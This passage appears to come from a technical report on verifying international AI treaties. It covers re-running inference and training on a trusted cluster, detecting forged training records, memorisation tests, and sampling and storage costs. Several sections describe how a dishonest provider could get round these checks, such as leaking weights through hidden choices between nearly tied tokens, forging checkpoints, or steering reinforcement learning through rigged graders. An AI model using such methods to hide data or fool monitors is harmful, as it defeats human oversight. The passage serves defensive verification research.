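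They tested four models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, their scoring method gave the worst possible score to about 0.1% of correctly generated tokens. Flagging every token with that score would cause false alarms, but accepting them all would let through almost any token. They therefore added a second test, which checks the token's rank before the seed's random numbers are applied. A token that fails the first test but is among the eight most likely counts as suspicious, and it can carry at most three bits of information. A token that fails both tests counts as dangerous.

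With both tests, the remaining capacity for Qwen3-30B-A3B was under 0.5% of the unchecked amount. A sender trying to avoid detection would need at least 200 times as long to send the same amount of data.

The false-alarm rate is less clear. The paper's abstract gives a rate below 1%, while its list of contributions gives 0.01%. If the rate applies to single tokens, as the method suggests, an honest 500-token answer would contain on average up to five flagged tokens at the first rate and 0.05 at the second. This difference would be very important in a treaty, where false alarms accumulate over many checks.

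The result also assumes a complete log, an unpredictable sample and verification machines that work correctly. The sender must not be able to influence the seeds, because the cluster checks each answer against the seed in the log. Rinberg and colleagues suggest hashing each seed with a secret key before use. Under a treaty, the provider should not choose that key alone, so the two sides could produce it with the same commit-and-reveal procedure they use to draw the sample.

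The ceiling would be lower if the recipient did not know the seeds. Rinberg and colleagues use a simplified model in which 2% of positions have two acceptable tokens and the rest have one. Under some further conditions, the ceiling in this model is about 0.02 bits per token. They warn that someone might find prompts where many more positions than usual have multiple acceptable tokens, so this lower ceiling is less certain.

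### An estimate for a large data centre

Half a percent sounds small, but a large data centre produces a huge amount of text. In 2026, Cankaya and colleagues applied the result to a cluster of 200,000 chips:

- Half a percent of 17 bits is a little under 0.1 bits per token, which they round up to 0.1.
- Each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second, so it could send out 200 bits a second.
- All 200,000 chips together could send out 40 million bits a second, or 40 Mbit/s.

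A one-terabyte model is 8 trillion bits, so at this rate it could leave the building in about 2.3 days. Rinberg and colleagues had estimated more than 200 days for the same size. The estimates differ because they assumed about one terabyte of output a day, while the cluster in the later estimate would produce around 73 terabytes by the same measure.

Cankaya and colleagues call their figure a worst case because it assumes that all 200,000 chips run only inference, nonstop and at full speed, and that the attacker controls every answer. An attacker who controlled a tenth of the answers would have 4 Mbit/s and need about 23 days. A provider that used many of its chips for undeclared training would also have fewer left to produce answers.

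The figure of 0.1 bits per token is itself an upper limit that a real sender would probably not reach. At the lower figure of 0.02, the whole cluster could send 8 Mbit/s, and sending one terabyte would take 11 to 12 days.

Other assumptions could make the estimate too low. The 0.5% comes from one model with 30 billion weights under laboratory conditions. A frontier model might leave more token choices open, especially if the cluster used a different type of chip and needed a wider tolerance. The calculation also assumes the sender wants every answer to pass. A provider willing to risk detection could send more, hoping the cluster would not sample the answers that would fail.

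Even so, a verifier cannot ignore this channel, which Cankaya and colleagues found to be several orders of magnitude larger than all the other hidden channels left open by their network tap. A tap and a statistical re-run would therefore not be enough to stop the results of a secret project from leaving a large data centre. They could still show which model had answered the customers, because a small leak in each token hardly affects that check.

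The most direct remedy is to repeat the computation exactly. If the cluster can require every token to match, the provider can no longer use rounding differences as room to choose tokens. This is a strong reason for a verifier to insist on deterministic kernels, or on complete records of the batches and software, even where a statistical check would be enough to identify the model.

Rinberg and colleagues also suggest that when several tokens are nearly tied, the provider's software could choose between them by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order. This would leave less freedom in the choice of token, though the two machines could still differ on whether a token was close enough to count as tied.

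Cankaya and colleagues propose taking the final choice of each token away from the provider. The chips would send the scores of about 50 candidates to a device at the data centre's boundary, which would add just enough noise to cover the rounding differences and then pick the token. They estimate that this would add a few microseconds to the roughly 30 milliseconds it takes to calculate each token. They present this as possible in principle, but an experiment is still needed to test whether the noise would remove the hidden information without making the answers worse.

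## Re-running training and detecting forged records

The cluster checks inference by comparing its own output with the recorded answer. A training run leaves a chain of checkpoints, so the cluster re-runs one segment at a time and measures how close its result is to the checkpoint at the end of that segment.

The verifier has to restrict which training histories it accepts, as well as check that re-run segments closely match the record. Otherwise, a provider that could freely choose the data, starting weights and code might write a false history in which every segment matches.

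### Checking one segment

At each training step, the chips calculate a gradient, a list of numbers showing how a small increase in each weight would change the model's error on the current batch. They then move every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. The simplest rule for this is:

W(t+1) = W(t) − η × g(t)

W(t) stands for the weights before step t, g(t) for the gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. If a weight is 0.500, its gradient is 2 and the learning rate is 0.001, the new weight is 0.498. Training for large models usually uses more elaborate rules, such as Adam, that also use earlier gradients. Each checkpoint includes Adam's running record of those gradients, which takes up twice as much space as the weights.

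The check has five steps:

1. The cluster loads the starting checkpoint, including the running record, and compares its hash with the commitment.
2. It loads the logged batches in their logged order, with the logged code, settings and random seeds.
3. It carries out the updates.
4. It measures the distance between the weights it has reached and the logged checkpoint at the end of the segment. (It squares the difference for each weight, adds up the squares and takes the square root.)
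5. It divides this distance by how far the weights moved during the segment and compares the result with the tolerance.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) divides the distance between the logged and re-run final weights by the average distance the weights moved in the two runs. Suppose a model has two weights that start at (0, 0) and end at (3, 4) in the log but (3, 4.01) in the re-run. The end points are 0.01 apart and the weights moved about 5 in each run, so the error is about 0.002. Without the division, a segment late in training, when the weights hardly move, could pass almost regardless of what the log contained.

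As with inference, the tolerance comes from honest runs. In *SciCheck*, the verifier trains its own model, re-runs some of its segments and sets the tolerance at ten times the largest error it finds. For a small image classifier, the tolerances ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. The upper end is dangerously loose, because a segment that the trainer never computed has an error of 1 on this measure. In one test, the trainer had honestly computed only the first 35 of a segment's 50 steps, but the segment passed because its error of 0.58 was below the tolerance of 0.65. The largest model in these tests had about 500,000 weights, far fewer than a frontier model.

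### Rounding errors and segment length

Suppose each batch contains 4,096 examples. A provider with 1,024 chips might give each chip four examples, while a cluster with 64 chips would give each chip 64. Both average the same 4,096 gradients, but they form different partial sums, so rounding makes the totals differ slightly.

When the cluster checks inference, it feeds in the logged tokens, so a rounding difference at one position does not change the text at the next. In training the difference carries over, because the cluster calculates the next gradient from slightly different weights. For a single weight, the gap d between the two runs develops roughly like this:

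d(t+1) = (1 − η × h) × d(t) + r(t)

The term r(t) is the new rounding difference, and h is the curvature, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the weight changes. Each update pulls the two runs together if the curvature is positive and the learning rate is not too large, and pushes them apart if the curvature is negative. When η × h is −0.01, a gap grows 2.7-fold in 100 steps and about 21,000-fold in 1,000 steps. A real model has billions of weights and its curvature keeps changing, so the formula cannot predict the error in a particular run, but it explains why long segments can drift much further than short ones.

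The cluster starts each segment from a logged checkpoint, which resets the gap to zero. Shorter segments therefore allow a tighter tolerance, but the provider has to store more checkpoints. *OVIG* calculated the storage needed for a run of a million steps that trained 25 million of a model's weights. Saving a checkpoint after every step would take 90.6 terabytes, while saving one every 2,000 steps would take about 46 gigabytes.

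*OVIG* also tested what a looser tolerance lets through. In the test, a dishonest trainer slightly altered its updates to change a few chosen predictions, and made the alteration as large as the check allowed. The table shows how often this succeeded for the language model Qwen3-4B:

| Steps per segment | 1 | 10 | 100 | 400 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing weights | 0% | 5% | 13% | 31% | 100% |
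| Comparing gradients (*OVIG*) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For an image model, comparing weights failed 60% of the time even with one-step segments.

The second row uses *OVIG*'s own measure. After the re-run, the checker calculates two gradients on the same batch, one at the weights it has reached and one at the logged weights. It compares the typical and extreme differences between them with limits taken from honest runs on ten types of chip. *OVIG* uses gradients because two equally large changes to the weights can affect the model very differently, depending on the curvature, and gradients reflect this. With a fixed setup, the check wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest steps. The worst rate was 1.1%, when the limits came from a different dataset.

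These results are promising, but *OVIG* relies on its own tests rather than independent ones, and those tests mostly involved training small parts of existing models. A treaty verifier would worry less about a few altered predictions than about a large amount of undeclared training, which should be easier to detect in the weights.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes another way to save storage when auditing companies that adapt models for customers. Its method divides the model into blocks of layers and saves a checkpoint at every step only for blocks whose results don't repeat exactly when training is re-run. For the other blocks, it saves a few checkpoints and recalculates the rest when an auditor needs them.

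### Making training repeat exactly

If both sides could repeat training exactly, the tolerance could be zero. On a single type of chip, software settings can already make training exactly repeatable for some models. Exact repetition is harder across different types of chip, but *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* solves this by logging how the trainer rounded.

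The trainer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds each layer's results to 32 bits, which removes most of the differences between chips. Occasionally, two chips' results still fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. If the chips were rounding to whole numbers, for example, 2.4999 would become 2 and 2.5001 would become 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded each result close to a boundary, and the auditor rounds the same way.

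With this method, three types of Nvidia chip produced identical weights when training an image model with 23 million weights and when fine-tuning GPT-2, an early language model, with 117 million. With the prototype, training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The team had to write its own version of one standard random-number function because the original sometimes gave different results with the same seed.

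The size of the log is the main obstacle for large models. For GPT-2, the log took up about 20 megabytes per step, even after compression, and each step processed only 512 tokens. At that rate, a run over ten trillion tokens would need about 390 petabytes, and a larger model would need more per token. The auditor used fewer than one in ten million of the logged decisions, so the log may be able to shrink a lot if someone can predict which decisions matter. The method also has not yet been adapted to training spread over many chips, which any treaty would have to cover.

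*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) avoids the log by making every type of chip add numbers in the same order. The work comes mainly from Gensyn, a company that wants to train models on computers owned by many parties who don't trust one another. The software slowed large matrix multiplications by less than 30%, and both training and inference of a Llama model with a billion weights by around 60%.

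Exact repetition also allows the refereed disputes described earlier to trace a mismatch to its source. *Verde* narrows the search first to one training step and then to a single operation within it. Repeating that operation takes the referee about a hundredth of the compute needed to run the model. With 20 checkpoints at each level of the search, each trainer repeats less than 6% of the run.

A provider might accept some slowdown for its own reasons. According to *DASH* (2026), companies increasingly train large models deterministically as standard practice, even though this can reduce the throughput of attention, a central part of the calculation, by up to 37.9%. *DASH* recovers some of the loss through better scheduling. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that DeepSeek made the whole training system for its V4 model deterministic.

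Even if training is deterministic on the provider's machines, a cluster with fewer chips would normally add numbers in a different order. It could avoid this by processing each provider chip's share of the work in turn and combining the partial sums in the logged order. This would make the re-run slower, and the provider would have to log exactly how it divided the computation.

### Proof-of-learning and its successor

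Even an exact match cannot rule out a forged record, as the history of proof-of-learning shows. Jia and colleagues intended the method for ownership disputes. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a public trust for training data and suggests using the same kind of record to check that a developer trained only on the trust's data.

Jia and colleagues claimed that forging a training record would take at least as much computing as honest training, but researchers later used less computing than that to forge records that passed verification.

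Choi and colleagues set a stricter goal, which they call proof-of-training-data. The record must show which data produced the model, even if the forger can spend more computing than the original run took. They split the problem into two conditions:

- Faithfulness: the declared data and code really lead to the declared checkpoints. Re-running segments tests this.
- Uniqueness: the provider cannot find a second, false history that would also lead to the same final weights.

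Checking that each re-run segment matches the training record is not enough to detect a forged record. A provider could declare the finished weights as the starting point of a run that hardly changed them, and every segment would still match.

Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty verifier may have an advantage here. If compute accounting has shown that the provider had no large amount of spare computing, the computing available to a forger is limited, and the problem becomes closer to the one in the original proof-of-learning. But compute accounting itself relies on the logged computations being genuine, so each check partly depends on the other.

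### Kinds of forged record

The literature describes several broad kinds of forgery:

- Joined runs. The provider presents the beginning of one run and the end of another as a single run, and leaves out the training in between.
- Invented checkpoints. Some of the logged checkpoints did not come from training at all.
- Chosen data or starting weights. The provider designs them so that an innocent-looking run ends at the weights it wants.
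- Added or missing data. The provider trained on data that it left out of the log, or logged data that it never used.
- Code that only imitates training. The program produces the expected weights without learning them from the data.

The defences are at very different stages:

| Defence | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Data order derived from a hash of the data | Choi and colleagues showed on small language models that checkpoints reveal the order |
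| Starting weights derived from the same hash | An informal mathematical argument |
| Tests of what the model has just memorised | Experiments on language models with up to a billion weights |
| Size of the weight changes in every segment | Experiments on GPT-2 |
| Matching hashes between neighbouring segments | Proposed in *SciCheck* but not built |
| Code held to the form of gradient descent | Proposed by Baker and colleagues |
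| Tracing samples of the data to their source | Proposed by Baker and colleagues |
| Checking that the model improved at the usual rate for its size and data | Proposed by Baker and colleagues |

### Random starting weights and data order

Shavit's rule that starting weights must come from a short seed does not specify who picks the seed. Choi and colleagues derive it from the training data. The provider hashes every item in its dataset, joins these hashes with a 32-bit number of its choice, and hashes the result to get the seed. Public random number generators turn this seed into the starting weights and the order in which the chips process the data. The provider can change the 32-bit number to run several experiments on one dataset.

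If the provider changes a single comma in one document, the seed changes, which changes the starting weights and the order of the documents. This makes it very hard to design data for a false history. To push the weights in a chosen direction, a forger needs to know what they will be when the model reaches a particular document, but the order isn't set until the whole dataset is written. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that someone might one day construct data that pushes almost any weights in the same direction, though they knew of no way to do so. If such data existed, Baker and colleagues suggest, the cluster could look for unusually similar gradients.

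The argument for the starting weights is less complete. Reordering the units within a layer of a neural network, together with their connections, does not change what the network does. Ten units can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, and real layers have thousands of units. A huge number of widely separated sets of weights can therefore produce the same behaviour, and a random start is very unlikely to lead to one particular set. The 32-bit number gives the forger only about 4.3 billion starts to try. But the argument assumes that these sets of weights are far apart, which Choi and colleagues did not prove. It fails for simple linear models, where training leads to almost the same weights from any start.

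A provider may object to a random data order because developers sometimes save certain data for a later stage of training. The generator can allow for planned stages and randomise the order within each, but this gives the provider a little more control.

### Testing what the model has just memorised

A random order helps only if the verifier can tell whether the provider followed it. Choi and colleagues found that the checkpoints themselves contain evidence of the order, because a model does slightly better on data it has just processed than on similar data it has never seen. They measure this for an item d and a checkpoint W:

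memorisation(d, W) = average error on held-out data − error on d

Suppose the average error on held-out data falls from 3.10 to 3.08 during a segment, while the error on one document falls from 3.12 to 2.95. The document's memorisation score rises by 0.15, from −0.02 to 0.13. This suggests that the model trained on the document during that segment, although a single document is weak evidence.

To test the order, the cluster takes a random sample of the documents logged for a segment and counts how many of their scores rose by more than the median for the whole dataset. If the order is false, about half should do so, and the probability that at least 70 out of 100 do is about 1 in 25,000.

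Choi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights on about 8.8 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, memorisation of each segment's data peaked at the next checkpoint and then faded. They found the same pattern in Pythia, a family of open models whose developers had published the order of the training data. A sample of 1% of the data was usually enough to detect it. The effect became faint near the end of training in the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million weights, but it was still clear at the last checkpoints in the model with a billion weights, which is encouraging for larger models.

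They also used memorisation to look for data that the provider had logged but skipped. They set a cutoff so that the 10% of held-out documents whose scores improved least fell below it. Perhaps only 2% of documents that the model trained on would fall below the same cutoff. If the provider skipped half of a segment's documents, the skipped half would behave like held-out data, and about 6% of the segment would fall below the cutoff. Dividing 6% by 10% gives an upper limit of 60% on the share skipped. For an honest segment, the limit would be 20%. In the experiments, the limit reliably separated honest segments from ones with 5%, 50% or 95% of the data missing. A high value is a reason to re-run the segment but doesn't prove a violation, because the true share skipped may be lower than the limit.

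Re-running a training segment can reveal data that the provider used but left out of the log, which a memorisation test cannot do because the verifier doesn't know which documents to test. Choi and colleagues secretly added data to one segment, either 50% more of the same kind of web text or 5% more consisting of computer code. The memorisation test found nothing, but in both cases the re-run ended clearly too far from the logged checkpoint, and the weights had also moved unusually far during the segment. This matters for a treaty because undeclared training data is one of the things an agreement is most likely to forbid.

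Later papers have been more sceptical of memorisation tests. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* notes that the tests depend on models temporarily overfitting their data, which may not always happen. *OVIG* tried a simplified version against its altered updates, and 86% of the alterations succeeded, the same as with no check. This is consistent with Choi and colleagues' own statement that their tests do not detect small additions of data or hidden behaviours planted with small changes to the weights. They also warn that a provider might hide changes by misreporting settings such as the learning rate, or by combining several forgeries.

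### Cheap tests on every segment

A joined run may contain only one false segment, which a small random sample would probably miss. The cluster therefore needs some tests that take little enough compute to run on every segment.

The simplest check requires each segment to begin with exactly the weights the previous one ended with, and the last segment to end with the declared model. *SciCheck* notes that without this rule, a trainer could have the segments of one run checked and then hand over a different model. The verifier can enforce this rule using only the committed hashes, without loading any weights.

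A provider can still join two runs when the hashes match, but it has to present the jump between them as a training segment. Choi and colleagues simulated this by switching from one GPT-2 run to another after the ninth checkpoint. The weights moved much further in that segment than in the neighbouring ones. The later checkpoints also showed no lasting memorization of the data logged before the switch, whereas an honest run retains slight memorization of older data.

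They then simulated a provider that hid the jump by inventing intermediate checkpoints. Each step was smaller, and the error on held-out data looked normal. But the invented checkpoints had not memorised their supposed training data, so they failed the memorisation test on a 1% sample.

Together, the new tests take about 1.3% as much computing as the original run, not counting any segments the cluster then re-runs. Choi and colleagues recommend re-running every suspicious segment and some chosen at random. The random ones are necessary because a provider that added data to every segment would make all the weight changes larger, so none would stand out.

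The cluster has to calculate these measurements from the committed checkpoints rather than accept the provider's figures. In *SciCheck*, trainers reported statistics on their gradients at every step, and forgers filled in the missing parts of a run with slightly altered copies of genuine statistics. Three detection programs did little better than chance. Given one forged and one honest run, they rated the forged one as more suspicious at most 56% of the time.

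### Holding the code to the form of gradient descent

The tests described so far work only if the logged program really trains the model. Baker and colleagues warn that a provider could submit "training" code that copies finished weights out of the supposed data. Re-running such code would give a perfect match, because the cluster would copy the same weights.

They propose requiring the provider to divide its code into parts that together have the form of gradient descent:

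W(t+1) = W(t) + u(g(1), …, g(t))

The function u is the update rule. It may use the current and earlier gradients, and each gradient must be the true gradient of the model's error on the logged batch. The simple rule given earlier is the special case u = −η × g(t). Adam and most other common methods also fit this form.

The cluster would run the parts as follows:

1. One part runs the model on a batch and calculates the error.
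2. A second part calculates the gradient from that error. The verifier can replace it with a program of its own and check that the results agree.
3. A third part, the update rule, receives only the gradients. It has no access to the data, so it cannot copy weights from there. Baker and colleagues suggest also limiting its length, for example to 10,000 characters.
4. The verifier's own program passes the results from one part to the next, and each part runs in isolation.

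This leaves the first part as the main place to hide something, so inspectors or an AI auditor can concentrate on it. The provider may have to submit two versions of its code, one arranged for checking and one that runs at full speed, and the cluster would compare their results.

Finding every hidden function in a program is extremely difficult, but Baker and colleagues think the cluster's task is easier. It only has to show that the code behaved properly on the logged inputs, not that it would do so on every possible input. It can also require intermediate results to match, which gives a forger many more numbers to get right.

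The verifier also has to check the data for encoded weights or instructions, which would look different from ordinary text. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the data's statistics with those of normal data, measuring how well an existing model predicts it, or asking the provider to show where a random sample came from, such as a position in a large public dataset. An accomplice could defeat this last test by planting material in the public dataset beforehand. The verifier could accept only older datasets, but the provider's models would then lack recent information.

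These checks on code and data have less experimental support than the memorisation tests. Baker and colleagues suggest storing the programs securely so that they can be checked with tests developed later, which might deter a provider from a violation that would take several years.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own answers. It answers a prompt, usually several times, and a grading program or another model scores the answers. A training update then changes the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, and the new weights produce the next answers.

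In reinforcement learning, the dataset does not exist before training, so neither the rule about data order nor Shavit's advance commitment to the data works. Choi and colleagues state that their protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning. They offer an extension for data that arrives in large portions, with a new seed for each portion. But each portion has to be large enough that the provider cannot try out different orders, and in reinforcement learning the weights may change after a fairly small number of answers. The provider also knows the current weights when it logs the next answers, so it could try to log answers that the model never gave and that would move the weights where it wants them.

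Baker and colleagues think the verifier might instead check how the provider generated the data. For synthetic data in general, they suggest that the provider hand over the program that produced it. In reinforcement learning, that program is mostly the model itself, so the cluster could use the inference check described earlier. A combined check might work like this:

1. Before the run, the provider commits to the prompts, their order, the grading code and a rule for choosing the sampling seeds. It can still randomise the order of the prompts, since these usually exist in advance.
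2. For a sampled step, the cluster loads the version of the model that supposedly produced the answers. The log has to identify it, because it may be slightly older than the version the step updates.
3. The cluster checks that this version gives the logged answers with the logged seeds.
4. It grades the answers again and compares the scores.
5. It replays the update and compares the weights.

A provider that could choose the seeds freely could generate many genuine answers and log only the convenient ones. This selection would be harder if the seeds depended on earlier outputs or, as in the inference log, on a value from the verifier.

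The provider's freedom to choose between nearly tied tokens matters more in training than in ordinary inference, because its choices become training data. Training is hard to repeat exactly because developers usually generate answers with one program and train with another, and the two can assign different probabilities to the same text. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes a method that makes the two programs agree to the last bit, however many chips share the model. This would also help a cluster with fewer chips than the provider. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes fully reproducible reinforcement learning, developed with the slime software project.

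Both efforts aimed to make training more stable or easier to reproduce, not to stop a dishonest provider. Such a provider could also manipulate the grading step, using a program that gives high scores to chosen answers to steer the model while every re-run still matched. The cluster's operators would need to inspect the grading code as carefully as the training code. If people gave the scores, the cluster could not re-run the grading at all.

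Some tasks also let the model browse the web or use other outside services, whose replies may have changed by the time of the check. The provider would have to log these replies as they arrived. A network tap at the data centre's boundary could show that they came from outside, but not whether an accomplice of the provider had sent them.

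## How many checks are needed and what they cost

Re-running everything in the log would take as much computing as the original work, which Shavit considers unworkable for large training runs. The cluster therefore re-runs a random sample. The required sample size depends on the smallest violation the verifier wants to detect.

### The sampling formula

Suppose a share p of the log entries is false and the cluster re-runs k entries drawn at random. One draw misses the false entries with probability 1 − p, and all k draws miss them with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of catching at least one false entry is therefore:

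P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For a 95% chance, (1 − p)^k has to equal 0.05. Taking logarithms gives:

k = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For a 99% chance, the 3 becomes 4.6.

| Share of false entries | Draws for a 95% chance | Draws for a 99% chance | Chance that 300 draws catch one |
|---|---|---|---|
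| 10% | 29 | 44 | almost 100% |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 26% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 | 3% |

The coverage of a sample of k entries is the smallest share of false entries it would probably reveal, which is about 3/k. For 300 entries, this is about 1%. If all 300 match, the verifier can be fairly confident that less than 1% of the log is false, but it cannot conclude that the whole log is true.

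For a given chance of detection, the number of checks needed depends on the share of entries that are false, not on the length of the log. If one entry in a hundred is false, each randomly chosen entry has a 1% chance of being false, whether the log has a hundred thousand entries or a hundred billion. For the hashes from their network tap, Cankaya and colleagues say that 3,200 random checks would detect misreporting of 0.1% of records with 96% probability, however much traffic passes through the data centre.

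This holds only if the violation grows with the log. A secret project of a fixed size takes up a smaller share of a larger fleet, so the verifier needs more draws to find it. Shavit calculated the effect for a related task, in which inspectors examine chips for stored traces of a forbidden training run. In his example, the run uses about 10²⁵ operations, and the inspectors want a 90% chance of finding it within 30 days of its end. They have to examine about 7 chips a year if the provider owns 1,000 Nvidia H100s, 771 if it owns 100,000, and about 77,000 if it owns 10 million.

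He also estimated how many inspectors a worldwide search would need. If there were 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would examine about 232,000 a year. If each inspector could examine 1,000 a year, the search would need 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

### When the formula is too optimistic

The formula assumes that the provider cannot predict or influence which computations are drawn, so the provider has to commit to the log before the draw, and both sides contribute to the random number.

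It also assumes that the cluster always recognises a false entry. If the cluster recognises only half of them, each draw succeeds with probability p/2 and the verifier needs twice as many draws. This matters most for inference, where a single short answer from a slightly compressed model usually looks normal. The two sides can get closer to an error-free test by treating a group of answers with several thousand tokens as one entry. (The formula also ignores false alarms, which need rules of their own.)

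Finally, the formula counts every entry equally, although a log may contain both one-second queries and training segments that occupied thousands of chips. For example, a log might contain 1,000 training segments of 1,000 chip-hours each (a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour) and 999,000 queries of one chip-second each. If 100 of the segments are false, they make up 10% of the computing but only 0.01% of the entries. If every entry is equally likely to be drawn, the cluster would need about 30,000 draws to have a 95% chance of finding a false one.

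The cluster can instead choose entries with probability proportional to their declared chip-hours. It lays all the entries along a line, giving each a length equal to its chip-hours, then picks random points and re-runs the entries at those points. Now p is the false share of the declared chip-hours, and 29 draws are enough. The re-running takes about as much computing as before, because 30,000 equal-probability draws would also include about 30 segments, but the cluster avoids handling almost 30,000 queries.

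Weighting suits a treaty because a provider that wants to hide a large secret project has to account for many chip-hours with false entries. Declaring fewer chip-hours for a false entry would make it less likely to be drawn, but the entry would then hide less computing. Weighting works badly when a small amount of computing can do great harm, as when a short training run teaches an existing model about weapons. To cover such cases, the verifier could draw part of the sample only from runs that change a particularly capable model.

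### Rare violations

Random sampling is a poor way to find a single false entry. If one of 10,000 training segments is false, a random sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it. For a 95% chance, the cluster would have to re-run 9,500 segments.

Baker and colleagues therefore favour running the low-compute tests described earlier on every segment to catch joined runs, which may contain only one false segment. Drawing more samples helps against violations that take up a substantial share of the log.

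The chance of detecting a violation grows over time only if the violation continues. If 0.1% of the entries are false every month and the cluster makes 300 new draws a month, the chance of detection is 26% after one month and 97% after a year.

### Deterring a provider that has to stay hidden

A verifier may not need a 95% chance of detection. Shavit treats the provider as a "covert adversary", one that will break the rules only if it can still appear to comply. The cryptographers Aumann and Lindell introduced this idea to design more efficient security protocols. A protocol can be useful against such an adversary even if it catches cheating only some of the time.

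A simple model gives an idea of how much detection is enough. Let G be what the provider gains if it cheats and escapes, L what it loses if caught, and P the chance of detection. On average, cheating does not pay if:

P × L > (1 − P) × G, or equivalently P > G / (G + L)

If a provider would lose four times as much from being caught as it would gain from an undetected violation, a detection chance above 20% is enough to deter it. For a violation affecting 0.1% of entries, this takes 224 draws, compared with 2,995 for a 95% chance. If the provider instead expects to gain ten times as much as it could lose, the chance has to exceed 91%, which takes about 2,400 draws.

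The model's weakness is that nobody knows G or L. A state that believes a secret AI project would give it a lasting military advantage may put G very high. L may be low if other states are unlikely to impose sanctions, or if the provider can pass off a mismatch as a malfunction. A state that is about to leave the agreement has little reason to hide violations. Relying on deterrence alone to justify a smaller sample therefore seems risky, especially for inference, where extra checks take very little compute.

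### A worked training example

The compute needed for re-execution becomes substantial for training. For example, a training run that uses 100,000 of a provider's chips for 90 days takes 100,000 × 90 × 24 = 216 million chip-hours. The inputs in this example are illustrative, and it assumes that each chip in the trusted cluster works as fast as one of the provider's chips.

If the provider saves enough checkpoints to divide the run into 10,000 equal segments, each segment contains 21,600 chip-hours of work, which the provider's whole fleet did in 13 minutes. Re-running 300 segments takes 6.48 million chip-hours, so a cluster of 1,000 chips would need 270 days, three times as long as the original run.

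With a million segments, each contains 216 chip-hours, so the same 300 checks take 64,800 chip-hours, which the cluster finishes in 2.7 days. The coverage is still 1% because the number of checks has not changed. The cluster repeats a smaller share of the original computation, however. That share is the number of checks divided by the number of segments, which is 3% in the first case and 0.03% in the second.

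The equal-speed assumption is probably optimistic, because a smaller cluster may run more slowly when it has to reproduce the provider's rounding exactly. At half the speed, all these times would double.

Coverage of 1% also leaves room for a lot of hidden computing in a fleet this large, since 1% of the run is 2.16 million chip-hours. By Shavit's figures, training PaLM, a leading Google language model of 2022, would take about 710,000 H100-hours if the chips ran at full speed. A secret project three times the size of PaLM would therefore be at the limit of what 300 draws would probably find. Finding one the size of PaLM would take about 900 draws.

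### Storing the checkpoints

Shorter segments save computing but require more checkpoints. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang calculate that a model's 405 billion weights take up about 810 gigabytes. If Adam's running record takes up twice as much space as the weights, a full checkpoint is about 2.4 terabytes. A million checkpoints would fill 2.4 million terabytes, and the provider would have to save one every 7.8 seconds. If the run had a million training steps, that would be one checkpoint per step, and segments could not be any shorter.

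The table shows this trade-off in dollars. The prices, $2 for an hour of chip time and $90 for a two-terabyte solid-state drive, come from a calculation by Baker and colleagues.

| Segments | 300 checks on 1,000 chips | Cost of chip time | Storage (terabytes) | Cost of drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 270 days | $13 million | 24,300 | $1.1 million |
| 34,000 | 79 days | $3.8 million | 83,000 | $3.7 million |
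| 100,000 | 27 days | $1.3 million | 243,000 | $11 million |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 days | $0.13 million | 2,430,000 | $109 million |

The total is lowest, at $7.5 million, with about 34,000 segments. At $2 an hour, the training run costs $432 million, so checking would add less than 2%. The best number of segments depends on the prices, and a verifier that wants a quick answer may prefer to pay for more storage. The table leaves out the time chips spend waiting while the provider saves checkpoints, which Shavit lists as a separate cost.

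If the verifier is willing to give up later tests, the provider can avoid storing most checkpoints by deleting unselected segments after each stage of training, as in *SciCheck*.

Another approach is to recompute checkpoints when the cluster needs them. Shavit suggests that the provider could do this in its own data centre, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe a similar replay from permanently stored checkpoints. Applied to the example, it would work like this:

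1. During training, the provider hashes the model's state a million times but keeps only 10,000 full checkpoints. A million hashes of 32 bytes take up just 32 megabytes.
2. It commits to all the hashes.
3. The draw selects 300 of the million short segments.
4. For each one, the provider starts from the last stored checkpoint and repeats the training up to the selected segment.
5. It brings the recomputed checkpoints into the cluster, which compares their hashes with the commitment and re-runs only the short segment.

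On average, the provider has to repeat half of a long segment for each draw. The total is 3.24 million chip-hours, or about 32 hours on its 100,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour this costs $6.5 million, so the method is not much cheaper overall than storing 34,000 checkpoints. But it moves most of the work from the small trusted cluster to the provider's large data centre, and the verifier gets its answer in days. The verifier does not have to trust the repeated training, because a false checkpoint would have the wrong hash. However, training has to be exactly repeatable, or an honest provider's recomputed checkpoints will have the wrong hashes too.

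### Inference and data storage

Checking inference takes much less compute. If the cluster checks 3,000 answers of 500 tokens each, it has to process 1.5 million tokens. Generating that many would take 12.5 minutes of chip time at 2,000 tokens a second, the rate that Cankaya and colleagues assumed for chips in a large data centre. Processing known answers is faster than generating them. Even if the cluster had to re-run each answer together with 99 others from its batch, the work would take about 21 chip-hours.

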